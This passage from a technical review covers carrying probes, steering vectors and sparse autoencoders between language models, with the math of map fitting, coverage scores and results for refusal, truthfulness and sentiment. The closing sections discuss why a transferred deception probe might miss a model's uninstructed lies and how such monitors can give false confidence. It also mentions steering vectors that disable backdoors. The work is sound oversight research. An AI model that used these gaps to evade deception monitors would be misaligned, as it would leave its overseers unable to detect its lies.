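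$$\sigma\big((hP_\downarrow + b_\downarrow)W_e + b_e\big) = \sigma\big(h\,(P_\downarrow W_e) + (b_\downarrow W_e + b_e)\big)$$

The decoder works out in the same way, so the new SAE has the parameters

$$W_e' = P_\downarrow W_e, \quad b_e' = b_\downarrow W_e + b_e, \quad W_d' = W_d P_\uparrow, \quad b_d' = b_d P_\uparrow + b_\uparrow$$

The transferred SAEs were much less accurate than the originals. The share of variance left unexplained rose from 0.21 in Gemma 2 2B to 0.42 in the 9B model, from 0.11 to 0.39 for GPT-2, and from 0.17 to 0.52 for Pythia. One reason is that a transferred SAE can only read and write within a space with as many dimensions as the smaller model's, which for Gemma is 2,304 of the larger model's 3,584.

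The transferred weights were more useful as a starting point for further training. On Pythia-160M, an SAE that started from them reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less computation than one that started from random weights. This figure includes the computation used to train the maps, which was only about 1% of a full SAE training run. It excludes training the smaller model's SAE, which took more computation than the method saved. The method therefore saves computation overall only if the smaller SAE already exists or would be trained anyway.

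In GPT-2, features that respond to sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently, while features for subject matter, such as food or animals, tended to transfer either well or badly. Most concepts that matter for safety are probably closer to subject matter. A feature can also gain a new effect when transferred. One that turned down an attention head in GPT-2 small still did so in GPT-2 medium, but it also turned attention up there, which the researchers found somewhat mysterious.

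### Steering Gemma into other languages

Single directions are easier to transfer than a whole SAE. Chen and colleagues moved ordinary probes from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M, and the transferred probes were about as accurate as probes trained on the larger model, averaged over eight classification tasks.

In one test, Gemma 2 was steered to answer English prompts in another language. The steering vector for each language was the difference between the mean activations on translated and English sentences from the European Parliament. The 9B model was steered with either its own vector or one transferred from the 2B model, and the result was measured as the share of 163 responses in the right language. Without steering, the share was at most 1%.

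| Language | Native vector | Transferred vector |
|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| French | 9% | 69% |
| Dutch | 9% | 53% |

Recovery is the share of the native tool's effect that the transferred tool reproduces. Chen and colleagues found that recovery was close to either 0 or 1 for most languages. It tended to be higher for languages more common in the text used to fit the maps.

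A recovery figure means little unless the native tool works. In the French and Dutch rows, the native vectors worked badly, so the transferred ones seem to recover far more than 100%. Chen and colleagues capped such values at 100%. Under that rule, even Romanian counts as a complete success, because the transferred vector produced Romanian in 1% of responses and the native vector produced it in none.

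### Why probes and steering vectors move differently

A steering vector is a change to an activation. Suppose that a map takes the source activation $h_A$ to $M h_A + b$. If someone adds $v$ to the source activation, the mapped activation changes by

$$M(h_A + v) + b - (M h_A + b) = Mv$$

so the matching change in the target is $Mv$. The offset cancels, and the vector moves forward through the map.

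A probe is a rule for turning an activation into a score, $w^\top h_A$. To use it on the target, researchers need a way to get from the target's activation back to the source's. With a reverse map, $h_A \approx R h_B + c$, the score becomes

$$w^\top h_A \approx w^\top (R h_B + c) = (R^\top w)^\top h_B + w^\top c$$

The probe for the target is therefore $R^\top w$, the transpose of the reverse map applied to the original probe. The constant $w^\top c$ shifts every score by the same amount, which leaves the AUROC unchanged, but anyone who reuses the source's alarm threshold has to account for the shift. The SAE is transferred in the same way, with its encoder using the reverse map and its decoder using the forward map.

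Suppose a map doubles the first number of a source activation and halves the second, so that $h_B = (2h_1, 0.5h_2)$. It sends the source activation (3, 4) to (6, 2) in the target. Steering the source with (1, 1) gives (4, 5), which maps to (8, 2.5). The target activation therefore changes by (2, 0.5), which is also the result of applying the map to the steering vector (1, 1).

As a probe, (1, 1) gives the source activation (3, 4) a score of 7 and another activation, (5, 1), a score of 6. In the target, these activations are (6, 2) and (10, 0.5). The reverse map halves the first number and doubles the second, so the correct target probe is (0.5, 2), which gives the same scores of 7 and 6. If someone moves the probe forward like a steering vector, it becomes (2, 0.5) and gives scores of 13 and 20.25, which wrongly ranks the second activation above the first.

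The two rules agree if the map only rotates or reflects the space, because the transpose of such a map is its inverse. Finding the rotation that best matches two sets of vectors is called the orthogonal Procrustes problem. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses such a rotation to carry steering vectors between models. It fits the rotation on pairs of directions for shared concepts, then compares each transferred vector with the target model's own vector, a random direction, and a vector transferred with a rotation fitted on shuffled pairs.

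### The best probe is not the best steering vector

Even within one model, the direction that best detects a concept may not be the one that changes behaviour most. Marks and Tegmark saw this when they compared logistic regression with the difference of means. Sadeghi and Becker studied a range of directions between two extremes.

At one extreme is the difference of means, or mean difference, $\Delta\mu$. At the other is the Fisher discriminant, which gives less weight to dimensions where examples of the same class vary a lot. The directions in between are

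$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1} \Delta\mu$$

where $\Sigma_W$ measures the variation within classes and $\lambda$ sets how far to ignore it. Suppose the class averages differ by (1, 1), and the variance within each class is 9 in the first dimension and 1 in the second. With $\lambda = 0$, the direction weights the two dimensions 1 to 9, because the second is far less noisy. With $\lambda = 5$ the weights are 3 to 7, and with a very large $\lambda$ they are almost equal, as in the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker measured $\lambda$ in units of $\tau$, the average variance per dimension, which is 5 in this example.

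They tested truthfulness (using true and false answers to tricky questions) and sentiment (using restaurant and business reviews) in the same three models. Because pushing harder in almost any direction has a larger effect, they measured each direction's effect at the strength where it changed the model's predictions on 200 unrelated sentences by the same small amount.

Probing worked best near $\lambda = \tau$, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering worked best much closer to the mean difference, between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$. The best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was for both concepts in all three models, and in 59 of 60 combinations of concept, model and depth when the researchers repeated the test at ten depths. The clearest case was Gemma, where the mean difference for truthfulness steered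 the model well but was close to useless as a probe, with an AUROC of 0.596.

The size of the gap is less certain. For truthfulness, the direction at $\lambda = \tau$ had 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% better. But the probe used long reviews, while steering used short prompts. When both used the same short prompts, the intermediate direction's advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen.

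### Transfer between Llama, Qwen and Gemma

Sadeghi and Becker then transferred both kinds of tool between the models. Three models give six ordered pairs, and two concepts make twelve cases. For probes, they measured how much of the native probe's advantage over guessing survived:

$$\rho_{\text{probe}} = \frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{transferred}} - 0.5}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{native}} - 0.5}$$

If the target model's native probe has an AUROC of 0.96 and the transferred probe has 0.89, subtracting the chance level of 0.5 from each gives a score of 0.39 / 0.46, or 85%. The steering score is the effect of the transferred mean-difference vector divided by the effect of the target model's own.

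Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the native probes' above-chance performance. Transferred steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the native effect, and did worse than the probes in 11 of the 12 cases. The exception was sentiment from Llama to Qwen.

Nine of these twelve cases were inconclusive by the researchers' own criteria. Before running the tests, they had set the threshold for strong transfer at 80% and counted anything below 50% as weak, and most steering results fell in between. Two of the other cases showed strong transfer for both the probe and steering, and one showed strong transfer for the probe but weak transfer for steering. The cases also aren't independent, since each model appears in eight of them.

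Differences are also hard to see when AUROC is near 1. Sadeghi and Becker recalculated the results using a measure of the distance between the two classes' scores, which has no upper limit. By this measure, the probes kept 65% to 79% of their original separation and beat steering in nine cases instead of 11. The loss could matter a great deal for a monitor, because a probe that keeps 85% of its above-chance AUROC could lose half of its detections. If the scores in each class follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.96 catches about 56% of positive cases at a 1% false positive rate, while a probe with an AUROC of 0.89 catches about 28%.

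The weak steering may be partly due to the maps, which explained only 13% to 47% of the variance on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment, less than on Wikipedia sentences.

The researchers also tested the effect of using the wrong rule. The table shows the share of native performance that each tool kept in four of the twelve cases. A negative value means the tool worked slightly backwards.

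| Case | Probe, correct rule | Probe moved like a steering vector | Steering, correct rule | Steering moved like a probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, Llama to Qwen | 89% | 84% | 93% | 85% |
| Sentiment, Llama to Gemma | 86% | −10% | 72% | 32% |
| Truthfulness, Llama to Gemma | 89% | 10% | 44% | 30% |
| Truthfulness, Gemma to Llama | 91% | 83% | 62% | −13% |

A team that tested only sentiment transfer from Llama to Qwen might not notice that it had used the wrong rule. Probes carried into Gemma with the wrong rule lost nearly all their performance. A rotation, which makes the two rules agree, did about as well as the correct rule for probes in ten cases, but clearly worse for sentiment probes carried into Gemma. The researchers did not test the rotation for steering.

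A transferred vector can also steer a model without resembling the native vector, the one computed in that model. Sentiment vectors transferred into Gemma pointed no closer to Gemma's own mean-difference vector than vectors computed from shuffled labels did, but they had 70% and 72% of the native vector's steering effect. Sadeghi and Becker think this is because most of the length of Gemma's mean-difference vector lies along directions unrelated to sentiment. Low geometric similarity to the native vector is therefore not enough to reject a transferred one.

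The gap between probing and steering was wider for a third concept, whether the model is unable to answer a factual question correctly. Steering a model with its own vector for this concept made it say "I don't know" more often, by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where its wrong answers varied between attempts, but by only 2 to 5 points where it kept giving the same wrong answer. When transferred between models, the probes kept 89% to 96% of their above-chance performance, while the steering vectors kept 30% to 79% of the increase on questions where the wrong answers varied.

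Reading does not always transfer better than steering. In *VERS* (2026), a steering direction from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters shortened the reasoning of larger Qwen3 models, up to one with 235 billion. The small model's natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in words, transferred only partly, recovering 63% of the variance in the small model's activations but only 33% to 39% in two larger models. This doesn't contradict Sadeghi and Becker's result, because an autoencoder has to capture much more of an activation than a probe for one concept does, but it limits how far their result extends to other reading tools. The team also tuned the steering strength separately for each model, so transferring the direction still took some work on the target.

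### Shared anchor prompts

Fitting a map between every pair of models becomes tedious as the number of models grows, since even five models have 20 ordered pairs. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (Kim and Han, 2026) avoids this by describing every model's directions relative to the same 300 prompts, called anchors. The anchors come from 15 public test sets and cover subjects from general knowledge to safety.

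For each model, they record the activation at the last token of every anchor, subtract the average, and scale each result to length 1. These 300 vectors form the rows of a matrix $\hat{A}$. Multiplying a direction $v$ of length 1 by this matrix gives 300 numbers, each of which says how closely the direction points towards one anchor:

$$u = \hat{A} v$$

The list has the same length and order for every model, however many numbers its activations have. Kim and Han compute the mean difference for a concept in several source models, turn each one into such a list, and average the lists to get $c$. For a new model, they run only the anchors and build a steering vector from that model's own matrix:

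$$v_{\text{new}} = \hat{A}_{\text{new}}^\top c$$

This last step does not exactly undo the first, and the choice of anchors affects the resulting vector. Suppose a model has six anchors, two each at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and one each at (0, 1) and (0, −1). The direction (1, 1) becomes the list 1, 1, −1, −1, 1, −1, and converting it back gives (4, 2). The result tilts towards the first dimension because more of the anchors lie along it.

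Kim and Han tested ten concepts, including refusal, sentiment, toxicity and sycophancy, in models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Phi and Gemma families. They held out each model in turn and trained probes on the anchor coordinates of the other four. On Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.95. In a harder test, they identified which of the ten concepts a prompt belonged to with 83% accuracy. With Mistral held out, cutting the anchor prompts to 75 lowered the AUROC only from 0.956 to 0.952, and using only Llama and Qwen as sources gave 0.954.

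The average of 0.95 probably overstates how well the method works, because the positive and negative examples for several concepts come from different test sets. The toxicity probe had to separate toxic comments from news stories, so its AUROC of 1.00 may reflect the difference between comments and news more than toxicity. When both classes came from one source, the results varied more, from 0.77 for distinguishing anger from joy to 1.00 for sycophancy. The refusal probe scored 0.81 on a new set of jailbreak prompts.

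The method also used slightly more information about the new model than its description suggests. Kim and Han chose the layer in each model that maximised the similarity between the models' directions. This requires a native direction for each model, and therefore labelled examples to compute it. The choice probably made little difference, because using the same relative depth in every model worked about as well, at any depth from halfway onward.

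For steering, Kim and Han used Mistral as the new model and compared the transferred vector with Mistral's own vector and a random one. The table shows the change in each measure between the strongest push away from a behaviour and the strongest push towards it. The first three rows measure the share of replies that a safety classifier judged safe, which Kim and Han use as the refusal rate.

| Test | Transferred | Native | Random |
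|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, WildJailbreak | +22 points | +31 points | +3 points |
| Refusal, JailbreakBench | +43 points | +44 points | +7 points |
| Refusal, XSTest | +46 points | +55 points | +2 points |
| Sentiment score, from 0 to 1 | +0.23 | +0.50 | +0.07 |

The transferred vector clearly beat the random one, and for refusal it recovered most of the native effect. However, much of the change came from making the model less safe. On XSTest, 86% of replies were safe without steering, compared with 100% under the strongest push towards refusal and 54% under the strongest push away from it.

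### Why Gemma fits poorly

Gemma was the exception in Kim and Han's study, which measured how similar two models' directions for the same concept were in anchor coordinates, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The average similarity was 0.79 among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, but 0.19 between Gemma and those four. The probes' average AUROC on Gemma was 0.74, and they picked the right concept out of ten only 16% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

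The average hides large differences between concepts. Gemma's similarity to the other models was about 0.62 for mathematics. For factual knowledge it was between −0.11 and −0.14, so a vector averaged from the other models would point slightly the wrong way. An evaluator who checked the match only on mathematics would have badly overestimated it for factual knowledge.

Part of the poor fit in Gemma may come from Kim and Han's choice to build their directions from mean differences, so it isn't necessarily evidence that Gemma represents these concepts in an unusual way. Sadeghi and Becker's probes kept 86% to 91% of their above-chance performance when carried into Gemma with fitted maps, while mean differences in Gemma were poor probes. However, the two studies used different versions of Gemma and different concepts, and nobody has run both methods on the same model.

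### Matching new models to one labelled dictionary

In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) try to reuse the labels of an entire SAE. Their reference, or atlas, is an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with about 16,000 features, each with a short description. They run the same 500,000 sentences through Gemma and a new model, record the highest value of each feature or neuron in each sentence, and match the two sets of values. A user can then pick a concept from the atlas, such as chess, and look for the corresponding neurons in the new model or steer that model towards the concept.

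The team compared five ways of matching, and the rotation worked best. In one test, they wrote sentences about what each of 454 reliably described neurons in Llama 3.1 8B responds to, then used the atlas to find the neuron from those sentences. The score is 1 if the right neuron always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The rotation scored 0.97 and linear regression scored 0.03. The regression had no ridge penalty, and its score fell from 0.85 with 10,000 sentences as the team added data, so the result is weak evidence about the regularised maps that Sadeghi and Becker used.

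The test was also easier than everyday use because the team had kept only neurons that responded most strongly to their own sentences. Puri and colleagues took random features from the atlas and checked whether the matched direction in another model picked out the same sentences. The rotation's AUROC in this check was between 0.80 and 0.86.

Steering with the rotation worked in every model tested. At the best strength, steering one layer of Llama brought the chosen concept into 27% to 55% of the outputs that would otherwise have lacked it, compared with 2% to 7% for random directions. Steering five layers at once raised this to 85%.

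## What determines whether a transferred tool works

When Chen and colleagues moved steering vectors from a small Gemma 2 model to a larger one, the vector for German kept nearly all of its effect and the vector for Czech lost all of it. Both vectors went through the same map, so the choice of models cannot explain the difference. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) argues that success depends mainly on the text used to fit the map. A map captures how two models correspond only where that text varies. If a tool depends on variation the text lacks, the transferred version is weak or points in the wrong direction.

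### Three tools and 110 pairs of models

Armstrong and colleagues worked with 11 open chat models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model can be the source for any of the other 10, which makes 110 ordered pairs of source and target.

The team's first tool is a refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. Adding it to the activations should make a model refuse instructions it would normally follow, so they counted refusals on 64 new harmless instructions.

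The second tool is a correctness direction for multiple-choice questions. For each of 50 labelled questions, the team subtracted the average activation for the wrong answers from the activation for the correct one, then averaged the differences. On a new question, the tool picks the answer whose activation lies furthest along this direction. The team tested it on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. The third tool is a sentiment probe built from 50 positive and 50 negative film reviews.

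For each pair, the team fitted a linear map with a ridge penalty on unlabelled prompts and carried the source's tool through it. They scored refusal and correctness by recovery:

$$R = \frac{E_{\text{transferred}} - E_0}{E_{\text{native}} - E_0}$$

Here $E$ is the refusal rate or the accuracy with each tool, and $E_0$ is the same measure with no tool. For example, Qwen2.5 7B gets 52% of the ARC questions right when it picks its most probable answer, and 78% with its own correctness direction. A transferred direction that reached 65% would have a recovery of 13/26, or 50%. A negative recovery means the tool did worse than no tool.

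The team dropped Mistral 7B as a refusal target because it refused only 9% of harmful requests to begin with. They also dropped the two smallest models as ARC targets because those models' own correctness directions did not raise their accuracy by even five points. This left 100 pairs for refusal and 90 for ARC. For sentiment, they compared accuracies directly because one target's own probe was right only 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

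### Ordinary questions and task prompts

The team fitted a basic map on 5,400 ordinary questions from nine sources, including arithmetic problems, programming tasks and law exams. For a second map, they added prompts of the kind each tool works on: for refusal, 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions; for correctness, the candidate answers to 200 questions from each test; and for sentiment, 256 reviews. They did not use labels for harmfulness, correctness or sentiment when fitting either map.

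The table gives recovery for the first two tools and accuracy for the sentiment probe. The targets' own sentiment probes averaged 89.5%.

| Text used to fit the map | Inducing refusal | ARC | TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions plus task prompts | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| Ordinary questions plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
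| Task prompts only | 101% | 87% | 99% | 88.8% |
| Arithmetic problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |

The 16% for ARC has a 95% interval from −23% to 46%, so the basic map may have transferred nothing useful there. The basic map's training text already included 600 ARC questions, so unfamiliar subject matter was not the problem. But that text included only the questions, while the correctness direction is applied to a question followed by a possible answer.

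A nonlinear map fitted on the same ordinary questions also recovered 54% for refusal, which suggests that the basic map lacked data rather than flexibility. Adding just 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the 5,400 questions raised refusal recovery to an average of 102%. Of the 500 runs, 97% reached at least 80%, and the worst reached 44%. Most of the weak runs targeted the smallest Llama model, where the native direction itself had one of the smallest effects.

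In one example, the paper transfers the refusal direction from Qwen2.5 7B to Llama 3.1 70B and prompts Llama to name three jobs in computer programming. Llama answered normally with the direction from the basic map but refused with the direction from the map with task prompts, as it did with its own refusal direction.

Random directions of the same size recovered about 1% of the refusal effect, and random source directions passed through the basic map recovered almost none. So the transferred directions did more than disturb the model. But in another case, Syed (2026) found that random directions changed behaviour about as much as a transferred one.

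The 102% recovery depends partly on the strength at which the team applied the directions. Of five strengths, they used the lowest at which the target's own direction made it refuse at least half of the harmless prompts. In a run that covered all five, the native direction produced refusals on 27% of harmless prompts at a fairly low strength, and the transferred direction on 28%. At four times that strength, the rates were 88% and 80%. Over the whole range, recovery was 95% with task prompts and 67% without.

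Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, found a similar problem when moving steering vectors between settings instead of models. Pinto compared each vector's effect in agent tasks with its effect in ordinary chat. In all five cases that allowed a comparison, the ratio of the two effects was above 1 at one steering strength and below 1 at another. For Llama 3.1 8B, the ratio ranged from 0.07 to 1.11. A recovery figure measured at one strength may likewise not hold at others.

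### The coverage score

Armstrong and colleagues derive a score for whether the map's training text suits a given tool. Researchers can compute the score before they try the tool on the target model.

Let $X$ hold the source's activations on the training text, one prompt per row, with their average subtracted, and let $Y$ hold the target's activations in the same form. A ridge map with penalty $\lambda$ uses the matrix

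$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

and turns a source direction $\delta$ into $\delta W$. Suppose that the models correspond linearly on the training text and on the tool's own prompts, so that a target activation is the source activation times some matrix $A$, plus an offset and random noise. The target's own direction is then $\delta A$ on average, while the transferred direction is on average

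$$\delta S A, \quad \text{where } S = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top X$$

The matrix $S$ is the only difference between them. It shrinks the tool along each main axis of the training data by a factor of $s/(s+\lambda)$, where $s$ is the sum of the squared activations along that axis. Where the text varies a lot, $s$ is large and the factor is close to 1. Where the text hardly varies, the penalty dominates and the factor is close to 0. The coverage score is the share of the tool's length that survives:

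$$c = \frac{\|\delta S\|}{\|\delta\|}$$

Suppose an activation has two numbers that vary independently, the penalty is 1, and the tool is the direction (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Over the training text, the squares of the first number add up to 99 and those of the second add up to 0.25. The shrink factors are 99/(99 + 1) = 0.99 and 0.25/(0.25 + 1) = 0.2, so the tool becomes (0.594, 0.16). The coverage is the length of this shrunken tool, about 0.62.

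If the two models are identical, the transferred direction should be (0.6, 0.8), but it points 38 degrees away because it has lost most of its second component. Steering harder will not correct this because it does not change the angle. The researchers can correct it by adding prompts until the second sum of squares is also 99, which makes both factors 0.99.

Proposition 1 in the paper generalises the example. It first gives the expected difference between the transferred direction and the native one:

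$$\mathbb{E}[\delta W] - \mathbb{E}[\delta_{\text{native}}] = -\lambda\, \delta\, (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} A$$

This is the part of the tool that the penalty removed, (0.006, 0.64) in the example, passed through $A$. The proposition then limits the angle $\theta$ between the two expected directions:

$$\sin\theta \le \kappa \sqrt{1 - c^2}, \quad \text{where } \kappa = \frac{\|A\|\,\|\delta\|}{\|\delta A\|}$$

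$\|A\|$ is the most that $A$ stretches any direction. So $\kappa$ is 1 if $A$ stretches the tool as much as it stretches any direction, and larger if the tool corresponds to something faint in the target. In the example, $\kappa$ is 1, the limit on the error is 52 degrees, and the actual error is 38 degrees. With task prompts, the refusal direction's average coverage was 0.995. At that coverage, the limit is about 6 degrees if $\kappa$ is 1 and 30 degrees if $\kappa$ is 5.

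The result depends on a linear correspondence between the two models' activations, which the team tested separately. Nonlinear maps explained only about five percentage points more of the variance in the target's activations than linear maps did. Linear maps fitted to small neighbourhoods of similar prompts did no better than a single linear map for all prompts. Assuming a linear correspondence therefore seems reasonable for these models, at least on text like that used for fitting.

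The team computed coverage in more than 16,000 runs. Its rank correlation with recovery was 0.67 for refusal, 0.71 for ARC and 0.68 for TruthfulQA. A correlation of 1 would mean that higher coverage always came with higher recovery. For sentiment, where the team used accuracy relative to the native probe, the correlation was 0.45. Recovery averaged 99% for refusal directions with coverage of at least 0.95 and 4% for those with coverage below 0.8.

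Those cutoffs do not apply to other tools. With the basic map, average coverage was 0.64 on TruthfulQA and 0.58 on ARC, but recovery was 77% on TruthfulQA and only 16% on ARC.

Coverage is also a poor predictor of which pairs of models will work. Among refusal pairs with the basic map, its correlation with recovery was −0.05, so much of the overall correlation must come from differences between training texts. The weak correlation among pairs makes sense because coverage depends almost entirely on the source's activations, while the error also depends on $A$. Suppose the target in the example doubles the source's first number and halves its second. Coverage is still 0.62, but the transferred direction is now only 15 degrees off, because the poorly covered part of the tool matters less in the target.

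### Why maps fail on new subjects

*Thinking in Different Spaces* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, reported a failure. They fitted maps from five larger models to four smaller ones, using either 200 questions from TruthfulQA or 200 arithmetic problems from GSM8K. They scored the maps by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average activation of the test prompts.

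| Map fitted on | $R^2$ on TruthfulQA | $R^2$ on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.34 | −3.83 |
| GSM8K | −1.73 | 0.26 |

All 20 pairs showed the same pattern. The paper concludes that models represent different kinds of reasoning in separate geometric regions, and that the geometry of one kind cannot be reused for another.

The later study offers a simpler explanation, that the maps were extrapolating. With nine subjects instead of two, a map fitted on one subject had an average $R^2$ of 0.48 on new prompts from that subject and −1.94 on the other eight. But a single map fitted on all nine averaged 0.47, and on each subject it scored at most 0.12 below the map fitted on that subject alone. A single linear map could not have fitted all nine subjects so well if the models had organised them in incompatible ways.

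However, a map fitted on eight of the subjects had an $R^2$ of −0.62 on the ninth, so a developer cannot assume that a large mixture of general text will cover a new kind of prompt. The number of prompts also matters, since the average $R^2$ fell to 0.27 when the team spread only 600 prompts over all nine subjects.

A transferred tool can work even when the map between the models has a negative $R^2$. Suppose a target's activations on three prompts are 10, 11 and 12, and the map predicts 13, 14 and 15. The squared errors add up to 27, compared with 2 for guessing the average each time, so $R^2$ is 1 − 27/2 = −12.5. The map still gets every difference between the prompts right, and a difference-of-means direction depends only on such differences.

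In the first study, Armstrong and colleagues also blended translated activations from the larger models into the smaller ones to correct wrong answers. At each pair's best settings, the correction rate on TruthfulQA was between 14% and 50%. The map's fit ($R^2$) had almost no correlation with this rate (−0.07), but the best $R^2$ for every pair was between 0.62 and 0.68, a range that may be too narrow to show a relationship. In the second study, $R^2$ on the prompts that define the tool predicted recovery about as well as coverage did, so $R^2$ can be informative if researchers measure it on the right text.

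Coverage may also explain some of the steering losses that Sadeghi and Becker saw, because they fitted their maps only on Wikipedia sentences. Adding unlabelled reviews and question answers to the fitting text would be an easy test.

### Model size and family

In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) had already moved steering vectors between models of up to 3 billion parameters. Some vectors affected refusal, and others disabled backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. According to Armstrong and colleagues, Oozeer's team fitted its maps on data from each task. A map fitted this way should have good coverage of that task, so these successes do not show how well a map fitted on general text would have worked.

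Agarwal (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Steering Transfer in Language Models*, reports that steering transfers between different architectures for most concepts in models above about 1.7 billion parameters and gets worse below that size. The average gains were small. Pinto gives Agarwal's win rates as 71.0% with transferred vectors, 68.0% with native ones and 65.7% with no steering, so the transferred vectors added 5.3 percentage points and the native ones 2.3. The recovery formula puts this at 230%, mainly because the native vectors had so little effect. The advantage of the transferred vectors was not statistically significant (p = 0.14).

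Armstrong and colleagues found no such size limit for refusal. With task prompts in the map, recovery was 97% and 102% for their two smallest targets, which have 1 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. Transferring a direction from the smallest Llama model to the 70-billion-parameter one gave 101% recovery, and the reverse transfer gave 96%. Average recovery was 102% both within and across families. The two studies used different concepts and measures, so Agarwal's limit could still hold for other kinds of steering.

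Model size did matter for ARC, mainly in the source. Sources with at least 2.6 billion parameters all recovered at least 86%, while the two smallest sources recovered between −25% and 89%, depending on the target. Those two models' own correctness directions barely worked on ARC, so they had little to transfer.

Without task prompts, average refusal recovery varied widely by target model, from 12% for Qwen2.5 7B to 81% for Gemma 2 2B. Kim and Han's anchor method had worked worst on Gemma, so how well a model family matches others seems to depend on the matching method.

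The team also transferred tools between four base models and several chat models, some of which were trained from those base models. With task prompts, the TruthfulQA direction recovered 99% to 101% between a base model and its own chat version, and the sentiment probe recovered 97% to 101%. ARC recovered 80% when transferred one way and 92% the other. These results are encouraging for following a concept through training, although the team didn't test any snapshots between the start and end of chat training.

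### When transfer saves labels

The prompts that improve a map could also help researchers build a native tool. Armstrong and colleagues compared three ways to use them: transferring the source's tool through the map, finding the direction along which the target's activations on the prompts vary most (which needs few or no labels), and labeling the prompts to build the tool directly. The sentiment rows show accuracy relative to the target's usual probe, in percentage points, and the other rows show recovery.

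| Tool and prompts | Transferred | Target, without labels | Target, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, 16 prompts of each kind | 103% | 92% | 97% |
| ARC, 10 questions | 44% | −76% | 70% |
| ARC, 200 questions | 88% | −14% | 109% |
| TruthfulQA, 200 questions | 98% | 86% | 101% |
| Sentiment, 10 reviews | −3.6 | −22.3 | −12.7 |
| Sentiment, 256 reviews | +0.8 | −22.3 | +1.6 |

Transferring a refusal direction between models saves no labelling. Anyone who has collected 16 harmful and 16 harmless instructions already knows which are which, and that is enough to find a refusal direction directly in the target model. The team argues that the transfer is still interesting because it shows that the refusal mechanism corresponds across models. The steering results alone show only that a direction that induces refusal in one model maps to a direction that induces it in another. They don't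 show that either model uses its direction when it isn't being steered.

For correctness and sentiment, the transferred tools clearly beat anything a team could build in the target without labels, but they saved few labels. On ARC, a direction built from 25 labelled questions in the target recovered 86%, about the same as a transferred direction whose map had used 200 unlabelled questions. On TruthfulQA, 25 labelled questions reached 99%. The transferred sentiment probe had a clear advantage when only 10 labelled reviews were available, but none with 50. A team that can get 50 reliable labels on the new model should probably build its tool there.

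### Choosing a source model

When researchers have no task prompts but can choose between several source models, coverage helps little with the choice, so Armstrong and colleagues propose another measure, map KL. They run an ordinary prompt through both models, map the source's activation at the last token into the target's space, and replace the target's own activation with it. They then measure how much the target's next-token probabilities change, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes. A low score means that the target can continue almost normally from the mapped activation.

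For a given target, sources with lower map KL tended to give higher refusal recovery (rank correlation −0.46). Choosing the source with the lowest map KL raised average recovery with the basic map from 54% to 67%, while choosing the best source in hindsight would have given 80%. Map KL is less useful for comparing targets on refusal, because typical scores vary by target. If researchers can find even a few task prompts, adding them to the map helps much more than choosing a better source.

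### What a deception probe would need

Every tool in the study was a single direction, and sparse autoencoder features and circuits may need different kinds of map. The study did not use the correctness and sentiment tools for steering, and it detected refusals by looking for phrases such as "I cannot". The largest models had 70 billion and 72 billion parameters and ran with compressed 4-bit weights, so it is unclear how far the results extend to frontier models.

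Choosing text to fit the map on is harder for oversight tools, because researchers need to know which text will cover the tool's use. For refusal, harmful instructions are the obvious choice. For a deception probe, researchers could take lies told by the source model and run the transcripts through both models. But the target would then be reading another model's lie, and its activations may differ from those it has when it lies itself. The ARC result shows that a difference like this can make a transfer fail, since a map fitted on questions alone did not work for a tool that reads questions with answers.

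Researchers could instead instruct the target to lie and use those replies. Those replies may not cover the lies of most concern either, because Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe caught few uninstructed lies. The coverage score would not reveal this gap, because it measures whether the map's training text covers the direction that researchers built on the source, and the target may use a different direction when it lies without being told to.

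## How a weak match between models produces false confidence

Without confirmed lies from a new model, a team has only indirect evidence that a deception probe has transferred. It might find that the two models' activations look similar overall, that the probe still predicts something on the new model, or that steering with the probe's direction changes behaviour. All of these can happen even when the models match poorly.

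### What CKA measures

The usual score for how similar two models' activations are is centered kernel alignment (CKA). Researchers run the same prompts through both models and put the activations into two matrices, $X$ and $Y$, with one row per prompt. After subtracting each model's average activation, they compute

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \, \|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

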